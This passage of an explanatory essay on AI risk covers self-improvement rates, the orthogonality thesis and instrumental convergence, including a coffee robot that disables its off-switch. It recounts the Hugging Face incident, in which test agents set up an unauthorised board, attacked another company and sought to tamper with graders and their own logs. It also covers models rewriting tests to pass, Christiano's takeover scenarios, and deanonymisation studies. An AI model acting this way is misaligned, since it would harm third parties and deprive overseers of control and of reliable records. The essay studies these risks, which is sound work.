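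METR, the AI-testing nonprofit where Cunningham works, studied the rate of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewing staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) adds that METR put the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research rather than to more computers.

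This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but it has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In any case, a doubling is about what feedback below the threshold could produce. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.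 McCandlish himself wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it's hard to say how much.

### Speed and the thing it builds

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why fast progress differs from self-sustaining progress. His model uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It divides how much each improvement helps later research, counting only what survives testing and makes it into the next system, by how much harder that improvement makes the next one to find. Gains grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

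In the simplest version, doing all the research faster leaves this number unchanged, because the researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. That would be the case for a system that thinks faster without thinking better, which could bring the next generation sooner without making the process self-reinforcing. The development cycle also limits the pace. If the number is 1.5 and a new system takes six months to train, test and put to use, a small extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however fast the research goes in between.

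In Burtsev's model, a process can pass 1 before anyone notices, because growth is slow at first. Laboratories that learn from each other can pass 1 together even if none has done so alone. For example, if each of two laboratories has a number of 0.6 from its own work and gets another 0.5 from the other's, the pair is at 1.1. Growth can also stop when the ideas within one approach run out. These results come from equations, and nobody has measured the number for a real laboratory.

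Suppose a system a thousand times faster than people does design a far more capable successor in a week. If the designer ran at human pace, as in the slow-down test, the same successor would arrive after about 19 years. It would still have whatever made it dangerous, but people would have had 19 years to study the earlier versions, and other companies would have had time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues expect a sudden acceleration to increase the risk because it leaves less time for safeguards and can turn a small lead over competitors into a very large one.

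Slowing the successor itself would help less. A chess grandmaster who takes as long over each move as a beginner still wins.

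## Whether ability brings a motive with it

A chess grandmaster can win while playing at a beginner's pace, but only if he is trying to win. Against his six-year-old daughter, he may use the same skill to lose without her noticing. Chess programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster, and a programmer could change a few lines to make one search just as effectively for the quickest way to get itself checkmated.

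A machine that knows everything and thinks very fast may, like the chess program, have to get its aim from somewhere else. Or great intelligence may bring certain aims with it, good or bad. Philosophers were arguing about a version of this question long before computers.

### From Hume's finger to paperclips

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason shows people what is true and which actions lead to which results, but never by itself moves them to act. A traveller can learn from a timetable that the 9:15 goes to Leeds, but she will board it only if she wants to be in Leeds or wants something else from the trip. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. That preference would be monstrous, but it would not involve a mistake about any fact.

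Bostrom makes a similar claim about machines, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

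Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis can therefore be true even if Hume was wrong and moral truths do motivate every fully rational being, because a machine could be an excellent planner and still lack the part of reason that responds to those truths.

The thesis is about which combinations of ability and goals are possible, and it does not show that dangerous ones are likely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. That claim depends on how people build AI. But the weaker thesis is enough to show that a machine's knowledge and speed do not determine what it will work towards.

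### Knowing what is right

Davis thought that teaching a machine to understand ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that was superhumanly good at manipulating people. Davis replied that such a machine would need to know what people consider moral, since someone who seems completely amoral persuades hardly anyone. If the machine understood human morality that well, he could not see why it would be technically hard to make the machine follow that morality.

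MIRI answered that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

Davis had suggested basing a machine's values on those of people who have died, and MIRI took Gandhi as an example. Programmers who tell an unfinished machine to do what Gandhi would want must define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and may get them wrong. If they wait for a finished superintelligence to define these terms, they must already trust it. MIRI also pointed out that people can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but disagree too much about ethics to judge its progress there.

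Davis now looks largely right about understanding. Chatbots have learned mostly from text what people consider moral, and they can explain why a lie was cruel or a promise binding. Getting them to act on that knowledge every time has been harder. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Persuasion about users who asked an AI to solve a programming problem and found that it had changed the tests instead. When they complained, it admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid the change. Soares took this to mean that the AI in some sense knows what its users want but does something else. These are users' anecdotes, and a model can apologise without understanding much, but they describe the kind of behaviour MIRI had in mind.

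*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, objects that Bostrom changes what he means by intelligence. The essay concedes that skill at planning could go with any goal. But it says Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could do science, hack computers and manipulate people requires it to have nearly all human mental abilities. Those include thinking about moral dilemmas, asking what makes a good life and questioning one's own goals. The essay considers it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine could do all this well and remain convinced that only paperclips matter.

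One reader replied that some famous intellectuals had a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy and still wanted terrible things. Reflection might also lead a machine to a goal that people would hate, such as ending all life because it had concluded that existence does more harm than good. The essay makes the paperclip example look less plausible, but the reader is right that goals that survive reflection need not be kind. In any case, a system that only searches, connects facts and reasons quickly has the narrow kind of intelligence, and for that kind the essay largely accepts Bostrom's thesis.

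### Horns and coffee

Some people find it reassuring that intelligence and aims are separate. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that those who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He wrote that the two occur together in people because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but that engineers can build an intelligent machine without giving it a wish to compete. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, writing that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

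A machine doesn't acquire a wish to dominate by becoming clever. But it might try to gain control even without that wish, because control is useful for many other goals.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep anyone from changing their goals. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, because many of the means, or instruments, are the same even when the goals differ. MIRI gives the mild example of an AI that improves itself and learns electrical engineering before impressionist painting. It would do this even if it had no liking for circuits, because building things helps with most goals and painting helps with few. Similarly, a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to own a football club will both try to raise money.

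In a 2019 exchange with LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish not to build safeguards into the goal.

Such a safeguard might work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the robot scores one point for bringing the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Its makers add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch, which lowers that option to 0.9, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot later heads for a wet floor and the chance that someone switches it off rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone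 is worth only 0.8. The robot then disables the switch, because 0.9 is the higher score.

The safeguard failed just when people had most reason to use the switch. A penalty of a full point would have prevented this, but the robot could still lock the kitchen door behind it, which its makers had not thought to penalise. LeCun's answer is therefore reasonable for a simple robot, but it becomes less convincing as a machine gets better at finding options its makers never considered.

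In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simplified settings, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps nine others within reach. If someone picks one of the ten outcomes at random as the machine's goal, there is a 90% chance that the machine must stay on to achieve it. But nobody picks goals at random. A company might want a machine that writes one report and stops, and switching it off afterwards would not interfere with that goal.

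Instrumental convergence also requires several things that the coffee robot has. The robot has a goal about something in the world, can predict how its actions will affect that goal, can physically reach the switch or the door, and gains more by interfering than it loses.

The retrieval-only system has no goal beyond producing its answer, does not compare possible futures, and has no means of stopping anyone who wants to unplug it. Making it a million times faster would not change this. Adding fast reasoning would help it predict the effects of actions, but it would still need a goal beyond answering and some actions to choose from.

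### Keeping a tool a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for paying too little attention to AI that works like a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but does nothing to make the driver take it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, showing people its results and leaving the decision to them. Bostrom discusses a similar idea, an AI that only answers questions, which he calls an *oracle*.

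Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn their tools into agents for two reasons. A system that acts on its own results is faster and more profitable than one that must wait for a person to act on them. Choosing actions can also make a system more intelligent, because an agent can decide which data to look at, which experiment to run and which calculation to spend more time on, while a passive tool has to work with what it gets.

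Some search tools already choose their own next steps. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and decides what to search for next, and it can continue for half an hour. Searching in steps helps in cases like Erdős problem 1043, where a searcher had to follow a remark in one paper back to the main work in another.

A deep research tool has an aim in the minimal sense, because its behaviour works towards a good report. That aim ends with the report and can usually be met by opening more pages. But suppose the best article is behind a paywall and the tool can send email. Emailing the author while pretending to be a colleague would then help with the report. Many users would welcome letting the harmless search system choose its next search and send email, but together these two changes give it a reason to deceive someone, even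 though neither makes it faster.

Even an AI that only answers questions can acquire an aim if its training rewards forecasts that come true. If a depositor asks whether a bank will fail, the AI can say yes. If enough depositors hear this and withdraw their money, the bank will fail. An AI that had learned to choose its answers for their effects would be manipulating people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that should avoid this. One part would produce theories that could explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. Training would reward it for accurate probabilities but not for effects on the world. It could also check the actions of other AI systems. If an agent proposed to delete a hospital's old files, the Scientist AI would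 estimate the chance of serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance was below a fixed limit.

The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, not a working system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to pursue it. Even if the design works, the proposal has two difficulties. Someone could make an agent out of the Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a certain result and carrying out each answer. The agent's aim would come from the person asking. And if Gwern is right, companies will earn more from systems that act than from systems that only answer questions.

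In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Michael Cohen (2026) describes a similar tradeoff. An agent that learns to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, if it can confidently do so, which means keeping people from controlling it. The remedies he lists include making an agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, training it to imitate people, and making it consider only the near future. All of these seem to reduce what the system can do, so he thinks countries will have to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom. If he is right, developers can keep a system harmless by making it less capable, and the main question is who will accept that.

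### Where today's systems get their aims

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that many people used to find this reassuring. They thought such models had no goals and would behave kindly if made to imitate a kind assistant. A user's instruction gives the model a goal, such as repairing a program, but only until the task is done.

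Companies now also train models to complete tasks, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program grades them, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts with high grades. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the grader runs ten tests on the result. The model can pass them by fixing the fault, or by rewriting the tests so that any program passes. If the grader doesn't detect the cheating, it gets the same grade for less work and becomes more common. Astral Codex Ten argues that this kind of training gives models the goal of succeeding at tasks, and predicts that the goal will extend to gaining abilities that make success more likely in general.

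Punishing the cheating works only when the grader detects it. If a model cheats in 100 attempts and the grader catches 60, training discourages the methods used in those 60 and still encourages those used in the other 40. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks models may learn to hide from monitors in this way, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

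In October 2026 the centre published CheatBench, which measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. The rate was 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. If ability determined how a model behaves, leading models would cheat at much more similar rates, so these differences slightly support the orthogonality thesis. They probably reflect how each company trains its models. Some of the cheating stops if the user adds an instruction such as "Do your own work", so the aim behind it is not always very firm.

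### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an aim of this kind led hundreds of OpenAI's agents to attack another company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and some had accidentally received impossible tasks.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about ways to cheat. On 11 July, most of the agents then using the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents eventually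 took part. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI apparently realised only several days later that its own agents were responsible.

Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the report, writes that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. It had first seemed that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of starting the board they had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the code. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test made no such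 check, so the agents could have handed in their codes and passed.

They were fast, found the right document, and connected it with their own situation, but reached a false conclusion. Their knowledge and speed helped them act on that conclusion, but the motive came from the test.

The agents also helped each other when it did nothing for their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to the others. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. One agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. MIRI had told Davis that a machine could understand morality without following it, and the agents that joined the attack are a very good example.

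Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least 20% of those the investigators studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scoring program. This is only partly reassuring, since people may have to rely on the same records. The finding is also uncertain, because there was far too much material to read by hand and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

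Misbehaviour was more likely here than in everyday use, because this was a hacking test and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* says that the public versions of such models would almost certainly refuse to carry out an attack like this. But it reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar attacks by their own models, so the cause was not just one badly arranged test.

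Pinker and LeCun's argument does not rule out a case like this, because no agent needed to want to dominate Hugging Face. Access to the company's computers looked useful for passing a test, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. The case doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal, since their runs ended with the test. They may not all have had the same goal either, because passing the test and helping the group sometimes conflicted.

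### Testing the explanation

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine the causes of an incident, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the company's planned fix would work.

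An experiment at Anthropic partly answers this question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on dozens of tests. It also hacked in a simulation of the conditions that OpenAI's agents had faced.

Earlier work suggested that this might make a model bad in every way. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft as a way to make money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Hacker Opus did not change like that. It refused to help when an ordinary user asked about carrying out a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. Anthropic could get it to do these things only by telling it that it would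 be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

This supports the view that training for high scores can produce behaviour like the Hugging Face attack. It also suggests that the resulting aim may be narrow, since the model behaved normally when nothing was being graded. That is less reassuring if models treat other targets as grades. If a company asks an agent to raise its monthly sales, for example, nobody knows how often a model would treat the sales figure like a test score. The evidence also comes from a single model, Hacker Opus, which Anthropic trained to be as bad as possible.

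### Christiano's reading

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto about the risk that AI will take control from people. He helped invent the method that made chatbots follow instructions, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

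According to the summary that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published with the lectures, he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He says that current training produces models that want high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This was her impression, as nobody has a way to measure that distance.

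Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), explains how the missing ambition might arise. If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score is to take over the grading. People would object, so the system might next have to control the company that runs it, and then anyone who could interfere with the company. The system would not need to wish for power to take any of these steps, because each one protects the step before it.

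He also describes several ways the process could stop. The system might get its high score and have no further use for control, it might avoid the whole course because of the risks, or people might notice in time. In the Hugging Face case, the agents stopped when their runs ended or they lost access, so nobody knows what they would have done after succeeding. Mowshowitz suspects many people don't believe such an incident could grow until it was hard to reverse, and he considers this one of the main points of disagreement.

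Christiano says he has no model for calculating the risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he put it closer to 10% than to 1% within a year, and at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The figures depend on different conditions, so they don't show exactly how far his view has moved.

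On Patel's podcast, he said he had recently changed his mind about how fast AI could advance because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Both are good reasons to expect more capable systems soon, but they don't show whether those systems will come to treat people as obstacles.

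## What fast retrieval gives people who intend harm

The retrieval-only system has no aims, so it will never come to treat people as obstacles, but a malicious person can use it to pursue their own aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misuse.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that how much power a machine provides matters more than whether the aim is the machine's or its user's. An obedient system could do great damage in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. But Nielsen is writing about machines far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and a machine that only retrieves information gives its user much less power.

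### Information that can do harm

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of his types is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. Another is the attention hazard, in which someone points out which of many already known facts would be useful to an attacker. A dangerous page in a library of ten million books is fairly hard to find if nobody knows which page it is. A search system makes it easier to find, although the user still has to ask a question that leads to the page.

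Pieces of information that are harmless separately can become sensitive when someone combines them, which is known as the aggregation problem. For example, a caterer's orders, a bus timetable and a list of staff holidays may together show which night a military base is nearly empty. A 2009 American executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the separate items do not.

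Postcode, sex and date of birth can often identify a person when combined. Suppose 8,000 people live in one postcode area. Over 80 years of births there are about 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth, so if births were evenly spread, about 87% of the residents would have a combination to themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding of the same percentage for the population of the United States. A hospital that removes names from its records but leaves in those three details therefore hides very little from anyone with a second list that links the details to names.

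### Putting names to anonymous people

A retrieval-only system can't identify the writer of an anonymous post if nobody has recorded who wrote it. Its user could look up clues one at a time and connect them himself, but that is slow. A system that also connects the clues saves him most of that work.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify a customer's record in film ratings that Netflix had once released without names. The agent received the records of 1,000 customers and a few ratings by one of them, with many of the stars and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that customer's record. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for a method that specialists had designed for this purpose and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three were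 right at least 97% of the time.

Ko and colleagues also tested a harder case than film ratings in a table. They took 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006, choosing ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent that could search the web. The researchers could confirm the names it gave for ten of them. In one typical case, no single search identified the person, but only one person in the public records fitted all the searches. Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In another test, Claude 4.5 was asked to carry out an ordinary analysis, and it identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

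Lermen and colleagues tried it on a larger scale. They collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed everything that identified them directly, and had an agent search the web for each one. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each search cost between one and four dollars. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours for each person. At three hours each, 100,000 accounts would take 150 years of full-time work, whereas the agent could search for them all for at most $400,000.

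These people had never tried to hide, so the success rate is probably lower for those who do, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers expect the rate of wrong names to change less, since a careful attacker can give up on difficult cases.

In a further experiment, the researchers started from a LinkedIn page and looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When at least 99% of the answers had to be right, a search by meaning alone found 4.4% of the matches. Having a language model reason about the hundred closest accounts raised this to 45.1%, so most of the success came from that reasoning.

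Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found the opposite. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on the public details of real people, and the best AI set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. Once the right name had appeared in the search results, the models chose it 91% of the time, but even for the most successful set-up it appeared in only 53% of the interviews. The two results are consistent because the right account was always among the candidates in the LinkedIn experiment, whereas on the open web a search has to find the person first.

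The newest models can often identify an anonymous writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 reviews that scientists had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. From a single review, with no web access and no list of candidates, it named the author 55% of the time. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised who wrote them. It had presumably learned from other texts how these people write and what they care about. The experiments on human authors cost about $2,700 in total, excluding some runs.

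People who have published more are easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. The figure was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year and 2% for people with none. An attacker could reduce mistakes by ignoring answers given with low confidence, since the model was correct 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%.

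Retrieval and association come closest to being harmful by themselves when they reveal who or where someone is. A violent man who learns which town his former wife has moved to needs no laboratory or special skill to hurt her. Wrong answers can do harm too. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right name was in the search results but the model didn't choose it, the model usually named another specific person. Still, a name hurts nobody until somebody acts on it. A government that identified every anonymous critic in the country could do terrible things with the list, but it would use police and prisons it already had.

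### A design and a bomb

Suppose someone wants to forge a seventeenth-century painting. He needs time to search for which pigments the artist used, expertise to notice that one of the published analyses tested a later restorer's paint, and the skill to paint the forgery. The retrieval-only system would save him nearly all of the search time. It would give him textbooks, but he would still have to learn from them, and it would not improve his brushwork.

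Identifying a stranger takes search time and some expertise, while making a weapon also takes manual skill and materials.

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began testing whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public information. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and kept all secret documents from them. By 1967 they had a design that experts judged credible. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

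The physicists did not have to produce plutonium, shape parts or detonate anything. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment on paper and the laboratory sent back a result, which no library could have done. They also began with years of training in physics. A perfect search system would have shortened their reading, but the project took less than three years even without one. Most of the money in the original American bomb programme went on producing the nuclear material, which is still the hardest thing for a newcomer to get.

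The experiment shows that keeping the design secret gave less protection than people might have hoped. But it is weak evidence about what a group smaller than a state could do, because it ended before the stage where a small group would face its worst problems.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Biology worries people more, because a germ needs no rare metal and can multiply. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The researchers randomly assigned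 them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They had planned for far more successes, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without.

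Other results from the trial suggest a small benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

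Both groups could search the internet, so the results of the group without AI show how much fast retrieval helps a beginner who has a laboratory and several weeks. About one in fifteen people in that group completed the core sequence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Some of what they needed may never have been written down.

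Beginners gain much more when they can do the whole job on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy on a set of biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one programming task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but AI made no clear difference on a test that required long written answers about viruses. Together with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that AI can already give a beginner a lot of expertise but much less practical skill.

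Later models may well do better in the laboratory too. The ones in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using AI, and the participants had room to improve, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process without attracting attention.

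In its June 2026 safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. It did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the first conclusion makes sense because expert advice is most useful to someone who has a laboratory to use it in.

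### What holds attackers back

Grey and Segerie write that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take teams of experts and large resources. Whether that is true depends a lot on the crime.

Stalkers and fraudsters are limited mostly by time. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents gathered public information about people and used it to write them deceptive emails. The recipients clicked on the links about as often as on links in emails written by human experts. A fraudster who could study ten victims a day can now study thousands. People who want to break into computers are more often limited by expertise, and AI helps a great deal with that too.

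Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It did make a nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, though this was far short of what the cult wanted. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who studied the group for the Center for a New American Security in 2011, attributed much of the failure to a lack of hands-on knowledge. The cult's scientists could already read the literature, so faster retrieval would probably not have changed much. An adviser who could look at a photograph of a failed batch and explain what had gone wrong might have, and current AI is closer to that than any search engine was.

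One cult is weak evidence for a general rule, and groups that gave up early leave few records. But the cult's case and the laboratory trial together suggest that attackers seeking weapons of mass killing have bigger problems than search time.

Nielsen worries that this could change. He asks whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap way for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Lack of knowledge would then be the only obstacle, rather than practical skill or money. He says nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he expects that someone will eventually find one and that very capable AI will make this happen sooner. He admits that he is relying more on intuition than on a detailed argument. He points out that the atomic bomb would have seemed impossible to anyone who didn't know the physics behind it.

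### The same tools for defenders

For anonymous writing, it is partly true that defenders get the same tools, as people who are less worried often reply. Someone about to publish an interview can ask a model to identify the speaker and then change whatever gave them away. Wen and Li tried several such defences on 143 of their interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the speaker. Removing names of people, places and organisations lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 75% to 62%. They then trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the revealing passages. Deleting those passages brought the rate down to 35% and removed less than 3% of the text.

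Having an AI rewrite the text can protect people even better. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes tests in which three AI models tried to identify the speakers in 53 interviews. When the rewriting adapted to each text, each attacking model identified between zero and six speakers. When the same rewriting model worked from eight fixed attributes instead, each attacker identified between eight and fourteen.

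All of these defences come too late for what people have already posted. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting an old account doesn't remove what existing models learned from it. Next year's attackers will also have better models to use on the same posts. AI companies could tell their systems to refuse. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction cut the success rate to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the instruction out.

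With germs, fast search would help defenders a lot too. They could have every relevant paper on a new disease within a second, but they would still need months to test a vaccine and make enough of it. Attackers' work is also slow, but they can finish it before anyone knows there is something to defend against. Nielsen adds that a recipe's effects depend on the world it is released into, since a germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Defenders therefore benefit most from tools they use in advance to improve ventilation or stockpile protective equipment, and much of that work depends on money and politics.

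### If the answers came slowly

The sufficiency test excludes a user with a plan, so misuse fails it by definition. A more informative test allows a malicious user but excludes everything else, including a laboratory, money and helpers. That user could ruin individual lives by exposing people, but to cause a catastrophe he would need something like Nielsen's recipe. A retrieval-only system could return such a recipe only if somebody had already recorded it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has. A system that connects facts might assemble one from published pieces. If it did, fast association and one ordinary malicious person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This possibility is the strongest reason to take seriously the intuition that an all-knowing machine would be dangerous. But the danger would then lie in the recipe, which would be just as deadly however the person obtained it.

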